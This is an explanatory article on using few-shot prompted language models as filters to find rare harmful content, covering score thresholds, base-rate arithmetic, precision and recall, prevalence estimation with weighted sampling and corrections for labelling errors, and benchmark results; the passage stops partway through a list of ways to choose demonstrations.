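# Using few-shot prompted language models to find rare harmful content in large collections of text

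## What a few-shot filter is and why rare harmful content is hard to find

A few-shot filter is a large language model prompted to pick out one kind of text from a large collection. The few-shot prompt contains a written definition of the category, a handful of labelled examples (demonstrations) and the item to classify. A prompt with a definition but no demonstrations is a zero-shot prompt. Prompting does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Platforms and AI developers use these filters to find text that breaks their rules, such as threats, fraud or encouragement of self-harm.

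Harmful text is hard to find mostly because there is so little of it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models, and hateful threats in 0.017%.

Suppose a team wants to search a pool (a large unlabelled collection) of one million comments, 400 of which belong to the category. The base rate, or share of the pool that belongs, is 0.04%, the same as for self-harm. If the team labels 1,000 comments at random, it should expect 0.4 positives (items that belong), and about two times in three it will find none. To collect 100 positives, it would have to read about 250,000 comments. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the pace of annotators who grade text from scratch, by category and severity, at roughly 25 items an hour. The job would take 10,000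 hours at that pace, and although plain yes-or-no labels are quicker to give, they are not hundreds of times quicker.

### A sample prompt and its score

Suppose the category is comments that urge other people to attempt dangerous stunts. A few-shot prompt for it might look like this:

```
Definition: A comment belongs to the category if it urges other
people to attempt a stunt that could seriously injure them. Warnings,
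news reports, and stories about the writer's own past do not belong.
```

Comment: "Everyone should try the roof jump this weekend, don't be boring."
Does the comment belong to the category? Yes

Comment: "Two kids on our street broke a leg on the roof jump. Talk to yours."
Does the comment belong to the category? No

Comment: "Dare you all to ride on top of the bus. Film it."
Does the comment belong to the category? Yes

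Comment: "I took a shopping trolley down that hill in 1998. Still got the scar."
Does the comment belong to the category? No

Comment: "You lot keep going on about the quarry. Talk is cheap."
Does the comment belong to the category?
```

*Can You Label Less by Using Out-of-Domain Data?* (Kocielnik, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same layout. Its prompts had 32 demonstrations, balanced between the two answers, and each demonstration included the definition originally used to label it.

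A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. At the end of the sample prompt most of that probability should fall on "Yes" and "No". Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two and took the larger as the prediction. For searching a pool, the balance between them is more useful than the winner:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.45 and other tokens the remaining 0.25, the quarry comment scores 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. Ding and colleagues compute the same ratio from the logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), a family of moderation models prompted with a policy and a yes-or-no question, adds two adjustable constants to the formula. One is a temperature that divides the log-probabilities, and the other is a small number added to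 both the "Yes" and "No" terms. Raising either moves the score towards 0.5. Google's evaluation used the plain ratio, with both constants set to have no effect.

The team selects every comment that scores at or above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as bare answers and misses the quarry comment, while lowering it to 0.3 brings that comment in along with additional harmless ones. The ShieldGemma paper prefers probabilities to bare verdicts because they let the user choose the threshold. A search relies on the order of the scores. A score of 0.40 can't be read as a 40% chance that the comment belongs, because half the demonstrations in the sample prompt are positives and nothing in the prompt gives the base rate.

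### From the pool to a checked selection

A filter starts with a definition of the harmful content, and the first draft is rarely good enough. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to improve it. Policy experts write the rules and use them to label a small number of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using only the written rules. The experts review the disagreements, ask the model to explain its reasoning, and rewrite any ambiguous rules. They repeat the process until they are satisfied. A gold set consists of items that experts have labelled as a reference for checking other labels.

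How broad the definition should be depends on who reviews the results. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) screened one million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with a prompt meant to catch any page even remotely connected to one of its listed harms. Such a broad prompt was practical because two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of such material, labelled every page in the sample drawn after the screening.

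Near misses make useful demonstrations. In the sample prompt, the warning about the roof jump marks the line better than a comment about gardening would. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), prompts with hand-picked demonstrations reliably beat the zero-shot version. The labelled examples that a search starts from are called its seed set, and a team with almost no positives may have to write some itself or generate them. Markov and colleagues generated self-harm examples with GPT-3, using templates that varied the narrator, the setting and the style.

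Scoring the pool is then mechanical but takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process the definition and all the demonstrations again for each of the million comments, unless the system can store and reuse that part of the computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces two open models that apply a policy supplied in the prompt, lists time and compute among their limitations. For its internal version, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and passes on only the content they pick out, so any harmful content they miss never reaches the model that applies the policy.

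People should review some items below the threshold as well as those above it. Markov and colleagues sent people some items with high scores, some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain, and some drawn at random. Their scores came from a trained classifier rather than a prompted model, but the same reasoning applies. High-scoring items supply positives, and uncertain items show where the model's decision boundary is wrong. The random sample keeps part of the data representative of real traffic and can include positives that the model scored very low. Repeatedly retraining a model on the new labels and letting it choose the next batch is called active learning.

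Finally, people review what the filter selected. Suppose it flagged 2,000 of the million comments, and the reviewers find that 300 of the flagged comments contain the harmful content being sought. These figures are invented, but they are enough to define the terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the pool that belongs to the category | 400 of 1,000,000, or 0.04% |
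| Precision | share of flagged items that belong | 300 of 2,000, or 15% |
| Recall | share of the category's items that the filter flags | 300 of 400, or 75% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags | 1,700 of 999,600, or 0.17% |

A filter with a precision of only 15% still makes positives much easier to find. About one in seven flagged comments is positive, compared with one in 2,500 comments read at random. This gain, called enrichment, is the share of positives in the selection divided by the base rate. Accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, is nearly useless here because a filter that flags nothing is right about 99.96% of the comments.

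Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. It also doesn't change the order of the scores, and for some definitions that order is wrong. Ding and colleagues had people grade 4,000 items on five levels of severity and drew the line between safe and unsafe at three places. They tuned a separate threshold for each line on a validation set, a small set of labelled items kept aside for this purpose. On user prompts, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of one moderation model, Qwen3Guard, still fell by 19.2% from the strict line to the loose one. The F1 score of GPT-5, which was given the rules for each line in its prompt, varied by more than 8%.

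### What the selection is for

A team can put the selected texts to several uses, and which errors are acceptable depends on the use. If people will label the texts, low precision is acceptable as long as the selection has a far higher share of harmful content than a random sample would. The team can also use the filter's labels to train another model. OpenAI suggests fine-tuning a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels when the volume is large, but the smaller model then learns any systematic errors in those labels. The team can also remove the selected texts from a corpus, such as web text used to train new language models. Every false positive then deletes harmless text, often without anyone checking it first.

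The last use is measurement. Platforms often report prevalence, the share of user views that go to items in the category, so widely viewed posts count for more. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21%. Prevalence cannot be calculated from a count of flagged items alone. In the invented example, the filter flags 2,000 comments when only 400 belong to the category, and it misses 100 of those 400.

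### Keyword search and trained classifiers

The oldest alternative is a keyword filter, which searches for words on a list. It takes very little compute, but a search for "roof jump" returns both the warning to parents and the dare, and it misses the quarry comment. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) lists low recall and brittleness to rephrasing as the persistent weaknesses of keyword filters and of early classifiers built on hand-made features.

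A fine-tuned classifier is a model whose weights have been changed by training on labelled examples of the category. It does not use the written policy directly. OpenAI explains that people label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the model learns a boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the model. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that harms also change, as new conspiracy theories or dangerous challenges spread, so classifiers need large amounts of new annotation at frequent intervals.

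Training a classifier for a rare category is also circular, because the classifier needs positive examples to learn from, and finding them is the task it was supposed to do. Public datasets can supply initial examples, but they bring distribution shift, a difference between the text a team builds or tests a classifier on and the text it applies the classifier to. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets performed badly on OpenAI's own traffic. The public examples were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the texts in OpenAI's traffic were much longer.

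Trained classifiers are still useful. They are fast and cost little per item, and OpenAI acknowledges that those trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its models that classify content by reading a written policy. A few-shot prompt is more useful at the start, when a team has a definition and very few examples.

### From GPT-3 to written policies

The method dates from May 2020, when Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (weights). They showed that it could perform a new task from demonstrations in its input, using as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. For yes-or-no tasks, they gave the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" and compared their likelihoods, which is the scoring rule described above. Their paper was not about harmful content, but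 Chiu, Collins and Alexander (2021), in *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3*, tried the model on racist and sexist comments. With no demonstration or only one, average accuracy was between 55% and 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing. With three demonstrations of mixed categories, it reached up to 85%. Half of the comments were hate speech, so the test did not measure how well the model finds rare content.

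By 2023, prompts had come to rely more on the definition of a category than on examples. OpenAI's work with GPT-4 used long policy documents, and expert-labelled examples served to test their wording. The gpt-oss-safeguard models of October 2025 go further by reasoning through a developer's policy in writing before they give a verdict. OpenAI fine-tuned these models to apply policies in general, so a new category still needs only a new prompt. That prompt is zero-shot unless the policy contains labelled examples, as many do.

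Large platforms now depend on language models for enforcement. Meta says deploying them led to the latest fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the *Guardian* that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

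### Few labels and new text

Most of the interest in few-shot filters comes from two claims that Brown and colleagues made in 2020. The first is that the method needs only a handful of labeled examples, while fine-tuning usually takes thousands or hundreds of thousands. The second is that it still works on text unlike its examples, because the model hasn't been trained on a small, narrow dataset and so hasn't learned that dataset's quirks. Brown and colleagues also wrote that few-shot results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models.

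The first claim depends on which labels one counts. Bonagiri and colleagues report that a model could adapt to changing kinds of harm with as few as eight demonstrations, in tests on YouTube videos, half of which were harmful. Eight labeled examples are enough for a prompt, but to set a threshold and measure recall, a team also needs positives that it has not yet found. Ding and colleagues tuned their thresholds on 400 items from a benchmark in which half the items carry some degree of risk. A random sample of 400 comments from the pool of one million would contain, on average, 0.16 positives.

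Few-shot prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, which removes one reason a filter might do worse on new kinds of text. Performance can still drop when the demonstrations come from a different source than the text being filtered. Zhang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 48 demonstrations from public benchmarks and asked it to separate harmful from benign text. F1 was 88.7% on the benchmarks and 79.5% on posts from Mastodon, a decentralised social network. The Mastodon score rose to 87.5% when they used Mastodon posts as demonstrations and added a written reason to each label, but this required someone to label Mastodon posts first.

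## What the arithmetic of rare categories implies

How often a filter's flags are correct depends as much on how common harmful comments are in the pool as on the filter. With the same error rates, a prompt's flags can be correct about 99% of the time on a test set and about 3% of the time in a large pool where harmful comments are rare. Simple algebra explains the gap and gives the number of comments people have to label to find each harmful one, as well as the much larger number they have to label to learn what the filter missed.

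### Precision and labels per positive

Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A pool of N items holds πN positives, of which the filter flags πrN. It also holds (1 − π)N harmless items, of which the filter wrongly flags (1 − π)fN. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take the pool of one million comments again, with π = 0.04%, and suppose that a filter has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 320 of the 400 positives along with 9,996 harmless comments, so its precision is 3.1%. Reviewers who read the flagged comments in random order need 1/precision labels, on average, for each positive they find:

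labels per positive = 1 + (1 − π)f / (πr)

| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Enrichment | Labels per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | – | – | 0.04% | 1 | 2,500 |
| Filter, f = 1% | 320 | 9,996 | 3.1% | 78 | 32 |
| Filter, f = 0.1% | 320 | 1,000 | 24% | 606 | 4.1 |
| Filter, f = 0.01% | 320 | 100 | 76% | 1,905 | 1.3 |

As long as false flags far outnumber correct ones, enrichment is close to r/f, whatever the base rate. The first filter has an r/f of 80, so it cuts the labelling about 80-fold whether the base rate is 0.04% or 0.004%. At 0.004%, though, reviewers would still read about 313 comments for each positive.

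The false-positive rate matters more than recall because it has much more room to improve. Raising the first filter's recall from 80% to 100% would increase its precision only from 3.1% to 3.8%, while cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase precision to 24%.

At a precision of 3.1%, a team that wants 100 positives to train a classifier would label about 3,200 flagged comments instead of 250,000 random ones, so the filter is useful for choosing what to label. It is poorly suited to automatic removal, because a platform that removed every flagged comment would delete 31 harmless comments for each harmful one. Filtering a training corpus falls between these two cases. Losing 1% of the harmless text may do little damage if the losses are spread evenly, but rather more if they include most of the safety warnings.

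### What balanced tests and demonstrations hide

Suppose a team tests the filters with false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% on 1,000 comments, half of them positive. Each filter flags 400 of the 500 positives. The first also flags about 5 harmless comments, and the second either none or one. Precision is about 99% for the first and 99.9% for the second, and accuracy is 89.5% and 90%. In the pool, the second filter has eight times the precision of the first, a difference that is barely visible in these test results.

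The test has too few harmless comments to tell low false-positive rates apart. If a filter makes no false flags on n harmless items, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate, f, is about 3/n. Having no false flags on 500 harmless comments therefore shows only that f is below 0.6%, and at 0.6% the filter's precision in the pool would be 5%. Showing that f is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless comments with no false flags.

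Nearly all of the pool's comments are harmless, so the share that the filter flags gives a rough upper limit on the false positive rate f without any labels. Labelling a few hundred of the flagged comments then gives a direct estimate of precision.

Balanced demonstrations cause a related problem with scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe classifiers trained on data in which the classes do not have their real-world shares. The probabilities that such a classifier produces are not valid for real-world data. If the right probabilities are known for one base rate, Bayes' theorem converts them to another. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general formula, which is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability that an item belongs divided by the probability that it doesn't:

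new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose scores are calibrated for a 50% base rate, so that when half of all items are harmful, 99% of the items that score 0.99 are harmful. The odds that such an item is harmful are then 99 to 1. If only 0.04% of items are harmful, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to about 0.0004. The odds for an item that scores 0.99 fall by the same factor, to 99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.04, which is a probability of about 4%. The same calculation gives 29% for a score of 0.999 and 80% for a score of 0.9999. An item is more likely than not to be harmful only if it scores above 0.9996.

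The conversion doesn't change the order of the scores, so a team that labels the 1,000 highest-scoring comments can ignore it. It matters to anyone who removes comments because they read a score of 0.99 as near-certainty.

The conversion also relies on two assumptions. First, the formula in *Shift Happens* requires that only the shares of the classes change, while the texts within each class stay the same. This may not hold, because harmless comments in a benchmark may be easier or harder to classify than those in the pool. Second, the original scores have to be calibrated, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident. The probabilities a prompted model gives to "Yes" and "No" are not guaranteed to be calibrated either, and the wording of the prompt can shift them. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows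 that an error in the log-odds stays the same size after conversion, but its effect on the probability can become far more important. If the right score was 0.98 and the model gave 0.99, the error looks small on a balanced test, but at a base rate of 0.04% it turns a 1.9% chance that the text is harmful into a 3.8% chance.

### Estimating what the filter missed

Suppose reviewers read all 10,316 comments flagged by the filter with f = 1% and confirm 320 positives. They now know the filter's precision exactly but nothing about its recall, because the positives it missed are among the 989,684 unflagged comments. Recall would be 80% if the pool held 400 positives and 8% if it held 4,000.

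Lawyers face this problem when they search company records for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. In the pool of comments, the true elusion is 80 in 989,684, or about one in 12,400. Two percentage points of those 989,684 unflagged comments is almost 20,000, about 50 times the number of positives in the whole pool.

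By the 3/n rule, if reviewers check n random unflagged comments and find no positives, they can be 95% confident that the share of positives is below 3/n. The table applies this rule to the 989,684 unflagged comments. Its last column gives the chance that the check finds no positives when the filter has missed 80.

| Random unflagged comments checked, no positives found | Missed positives, at most | Recall, at least | Chance of finding none if 80 were missed |
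|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,969 | 10% | 92% |
| 2,399 | 1,238 | 21% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 52% | 44% |
| 37,000 | 80 | 80% | 5% |

If the team checks 1,000 comments, it will almost certainly find no positives, but that result would be compatible with a recall of 10%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the team would have to check about 37,000 comments and find no positives, and finding none is unlikely unless recall is well above 80%.

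Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can make recall look perfect when it isn't. This gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to check fewer documents, since they are then less likely to find a relevant document that the search missed. Even samples that do include missed documents tend to overestimate recall. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so true recall is 25%, but estimates based on 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%. Webber recommends reporting an interval and using most of the labels on unretrieved documents. Across the cases he simulated, putting 20% of the labels on retrieved documents and 80% on the rest came close to the narrowest possible interval for recall, although it made the estimate of precision less exact.

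### Unbiased estimates from an enriched sample

A team that labels mostly flagged comments gets more positives, but its sample no longer resembles the pool. It can correct for this if it knows each comment's chance of being chosen. A comment with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten comments, and one with a one-in-250 chance stands for 250. The team weights each positive by the inverse of its chance and adds up the weights to estimate the number of positives in the pool. If every comment had some chance of being chosen, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions.

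Suppose the team can label 5,000 comments and follows Webber's 20–80 split. It labels 1,000 of the 10,316 flagged comments, so each represents 10.3, and 4,000 of the 989,684 unflagged ones, so each represents 247. On average it finds 31 positives among the flagged comments it labels, which represent 320 among all flagged comments. Dividing the positives by the 5,000 labels without weighting would put the base rate at about 0.6%, some 15 times too high.

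On average, the team finds only 0.32 positives among the unflagged comments it labels. About 72% of the time it finds none, and its estimate is close to 320. About 23% of the time it finds one, and the estimate rises to about 570. Over all outcomes, the estimate averages 400, which is the correct value. A single estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 150, compared with about 280 for 5,000 purely random labels. Matching the weighted sample's precision would take about 17,500 random labels.

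YouTube published an account of this method in 2019. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu explains that the platform needs about 100 positives to keep the relative error within 20%, and that uniform samples for its rarer policies more often than not contain no violating videos. YouTube therefore uses a classifier's scores to decide which videos people review. Under the simplest version of the method, the best sampling rate for videos with a given score is proportional to the square root of the share that break the rules. In the pool of comments, that share is about 380 times as high among flagged comments as among unflagged ones, so a flagged comment should be about 20 times as likely to be selected. The 20–80 split makes it 24 times as likely.

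Nobody knows these shares in advance. Liu reports that the classifier's scores usually can't serve as probabilities, because its developers train it on data with extra positives. Past reviews can provide estimates instead, but they contain few positives among low-scoring videos. If a group of low-scoring videos has produced no positives so far, its estimated share is zero and the method stops sampling from it, so later reviews can't correct the estimate if it is wrong. People who break the rules may also learn to make videos that score low. Liu's remedy is to draw between a tenth and a half of the sample without regard to the scores. This also limits how many videos any one reviewed video can represent.

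Zero counts make the estimate look more certain than it is. In a simulated example, Liu found that when the low-risk group produced no positives, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small. Ordinary confidence intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos. YouTube uses the stratified Wilson interval, which accounts for small counts in each score group. YouTube's full method more than tripled the number of positives in its samples and narrowed its confidence intervals by more than 30%.

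Too much enrichment can make an estimate less precise. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, who built a similar system at Pinterest, simulated samples of 10,000 from a population with a base rate of 0.5% (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). Choosing items by views multiplied by risk score, instead of by views alone, raised the share of positives in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of positives to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

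### Correcting for labelling errors

So far every label has been correct. Real reviewers make mistakes, and so do language models when they label the sample in place of people. Rogan and Gladen worked out the standard correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Let r and f now describe whoever does the labelling, and let p be the share of a random sample that they label positive. Some of those labels are correct and some are false:

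p = πr + (1 − π)f

Moving the terms that contain π to one side gives p − f = π(r − f), and therefore:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

The correction makes little difference when a category is common and false positives and false negatives roughly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them, with a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected figure is (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058), or 26.5%.

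The correction matters much more for rarer categories. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. Correcting for a recall of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1% lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the false-positive rate was measured on only 32 people without HIV.

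The filter with f = 1% flags 1.0316% of the comments in the pool. With the exact error rates, the formula gives (0.010316 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01), or the correct 0.04%. But if the team believes that f is 0.9%, the formula gives 0.17%, about four times the true value. If it believes that f is 1.1%, the formula gives −0.09%, which is impossible. Getting the standard error of the estimated prevalence down to 0.01 percentage points would take a separate validation set of about 1.6 million harmless comments, more than the pool contains. Labeling a sample of the flagged comments to measure directly what share are positive, and then estimating the misses separately, is far easier.

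Errors in the labels themselves can still distort the estimate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations will produce about as many false positives as true ones. Weighting does not protect against this. In the 5,000-label sample above, the same error rate would add about four false positives among the unflagged comments. Each stands for 247 comments, so the estimate would rise from 400 to about 1,400, much as it would with a purely random sample. An expert can recheck four or five comments in a few minutes. Before accepting a suspicious rise as real, Pinterest has experts review the positives that influenced it most.

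Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the share of the whole pool that the model flags and subtracts the model's average overcount in a small sample that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method's estimates vary less than Rogan and Gladen's in large samples when the labelled items are a random subset. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method becomes biased if the labelled set has a different base rate from the pool. Rogan and Gladen's correction avoids this bias as long as r and f are the same in both.

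Neither prediction-powered inference nor Rogan and Gladen's correction helps much with a category this rare. With the filter's figures, Chen and colleagues' formulas give prediction-powered inference a standard error about five times as large as that of simply counting the positives in the labelled sample. For Rogan and Gladen's correction, it is about six times as large. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which gives the model's labels less weight, has a variance only about 2% lower than the simple count's. When the team instead used the same filter to choose which comments people would label, 5,000 labels were as useful as about 17,500 chosen without it.

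### Error rates that the formulas take as given

All these calculations start from assumed values of r and f. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that a model's answers alone do not determine the base rate unless something limits its error rates. *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that flags nothing, where only independent labels can show whether the pool is harmless or the model misses everything.

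Using values of r and f from a benchmark is also risky, because they are averages over the benchmark's texts. A filter that confuses warnings with dares will have a low false-positive rate on gardening comments and a high one in a forum for worried parents. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses that the labelled data used for a correction must be representative of the target and large enough. When it applied Rogan and Gladen's correction to both sides of a comparison, the interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to show which side was higher.

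An average also doesn't show whether errors cluster. Suppose a team runs five versions of a prompt and accepts the majority answer. If each version wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments, independently of the others, the majority will wrongly flag about 0.001%, or 10 comments in the pool. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority will still wrongly flag about 10,000. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examines repeated model judgments whose errors are correlated. In its simulations, majority voting gave a biased estimate of the base rate in every setting, while the two methods that combined the model's answers with human labels were off by no more than one percentage point.

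Clustered false positives can be fairly easy to fix. If most of the 10,000 are news reports about accidents, reviewers will notice after reading a few dozen, and a clearer exclusion in the definition may remove them. Clustered misses are harder to notice. The 80 positives that the filter missed could all use the same slang, so that recall is 80% overall but zero for the group that uses it. The flagged comments would then contain no examples of that slang labelled as harmful for training a classifier.

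## Benchmark experiments on how few labels are enough

Benchmark experiments measure the error rates assumed in the arithmetic above and test whether a filter needs only a handful of labels. On a single yes-or-no question, most of the benefit of demonstrations usually comes from the first eight to 32. Trained classifiers need between about 100 and several thousand labels to match prompted models, and on some tasks they don't clearly match them at all. However, researchers used hundreds or thousands of labels beyond those in the prompt to choose the demonstrations and measure the results.

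### Eight demonstrations on YouTube titles

Bonagiri and colleagues asked four language models to classify YouTube videos as harmful or harmless from their titles. The videos come from a collection of 19,422 that covers misinformation, hate, clickbait, sexual content, physical danger and addictive content such as gambling. Crowdworkers, domain experts and a GPT model each labelled the videos, and the majority label counted as correct. The experiment used 3,000 of these videos, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

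| Method | Accuracy with no demonstrations | Accuracy with 12 or 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google's toxicity classifier) | 50% | – |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56% | – |
| Matching network | – | 67% |
| Prototypical network | – | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 79% |

Matching networks and prototypical networks are older few-shot methods that turn texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Matching networks compare a new text with the labelled examples, while prototypical networks compare it with an average for each class. With the same number of examples, GPT-4o mini beat the better of the two by 11 percentage points.

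The comparison with Perspective and OpenAI Moderation is much weaker evidence. Perspective caught 98% of the harmful titles, but its precision of 50.2% implies that it also flagged about 97% of the harmless ones. OpenAI Moderation caught 87% of the harmful titles and, by the same calculation, flagged about 75% of the harmless ones. Both thresholds were probably far too low for these titles. Perspective also looks for toxic language, which a gambling advert or a clickbait headline may not contain. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their prompts with widely used products rather than the full range of fine-tuned classifiers.

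The number of demonstrations hardly mattered. GPT-4o mini classified 78.2% of titles correctly with eight demonstrations and 78.1% with 14, perhaps because a short title has few features for examples to illustrate. Adding written definitions of the six kinds of harm gained at most 0.4 points. Domain experts scored 91%, but their own labels had helped determine the correct answers. Labels from a GPT model had also been used, which may have favoured the GPT models in the test.

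Results on two other datasets were less consistent. On social media posts labelled for hate speech, eight demonstrations raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77% to 94%, while GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed between 91% and 92% with or without them. On a set of toxic comments, demonstrations lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from about 75% to 73% in one of the paper's tables but raised it from 71% to 89% in another. Until this discrepancy is explained, the toxic comment results can't be used as evidence for or against the method.

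An accuracy of 79% on a balanced test would also be poor for a rare category. If GPT-4o mini makes mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless titles, its recall is 79% and its false-positive rate is 21%. At a base rate of 0.04%, its precision would be about 0.15%, and reviewers would read roughly 680 flagged items for each positive. If they read titles at random, they would read 2,500 for each positive, less than four times as many.

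### From no demonstrations to 192

Zhang and colleagues tested longer prompts for detecting toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews. They compared prompted models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with BERT, a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on each task's full training set. The table gives the F1 scores of BERT and Llama 3.1, with the number of training labels or demonstrations in brackets.

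| Task | BERT | Llama, random demonstrations | Llama, similar demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 96.9% (4,000) | 97.1% (128) | 97.1% (64) |
| Spam | 98.5% (4,459) | 97.0% (128) | 99.4% (128) |
| Negative reviews | 92.3% (67,349) | 95.9% (16) | 94.5% (128) |

On toxicity, prompting with 128 random demonstrations did as well as training on 4,000 labels. Prompting won on spam, but it needed the same number of labels as BERT, because it searched all 4,459 labelled messages to find the 128 most similar to each new message. The comparison also slightly favours prompting because the table shows its best result from several prompt lengths, measured on the test data.

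Adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping. Spam scores levelled off after about 32, and every model exceeded 90% on film reviews regardless of the number of demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which studies how to detect illicit promotion, also found diminishing returns after 16 to 32 demonstrations for yes-or-no decisions, while decisions among several categories needed more. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), which classified software requirements, a model with 4 billion parameters even performed worse as the prompt grew, whereas the largest models improved or held steady.

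A broader definition of harm needed longer prompts. When Zhang and colleagues combined the three tasks into one category called "harmful", Llama's F1 rose from 88.7% with 48 demonstrations to 91.8% with 192. The models had started to flag more harmless text. Adding a few sentences to the task description to define each type of harm and give examples reduced those false positives and raised F1 to 93.4%, about half the gain from the 144 extra labeled demonstrations.

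The 48-demonstration prompt is the one that lost accuracy on Mastodon posts. The error rates are more informative than the F1 scores. The last column applies the error rates to a pool with a base rate of 0.04%.

| Demonstrations | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Labels per positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | 88.3% | 20.3% | 79.5% | about 580 |
| Mastodon posts | 83.6% | 22.4% | 77.0% | about 670 |
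| Mastodon posts with reasons | 80.0% | 1.9% | 87.5% | about 60 |

Demonstrations from Mastodon made the filter slightly worse until each included a reason for its label. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the reasons after being given the correct labels. With the reasons included, F1 was only eight points higher than with the benchmark demonstrations, but at these error rates reviewers of a rare category would do about a tenth of the work.

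Zhang and colleagues' sampling method probably exaggerates this gain. They ran Llama with 48 benchmark demonstrations on 15,000 random posts, and it flagged 2,384. They then drew 1,500 posts from the flagged group and 1,500 from the rest, so each flagged post in the test set represents 1.6 posts from the original sample and each unflagged post represents 8.4. As a result, the test set contains too few of the harmful posts that Llama missed and too many of the harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. If the filter in the first row made nearly the same decisions as this screening model, weighting the posts to correct the imbalance lowers the filter's recall from 88% to about 60% and its false-positive rate from 20% to about 5%.

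### How to choose the demonstrations

A random set of demonstrations can serve for every item in the pool. The other common methods choose a new set for each item from a larger collection of labelled texts:

- **Word overlap.** A formula called BM25 ranks labelled texts by the words or phrases they share with the new item. Rare words count for more, and the formula adjusts for length.
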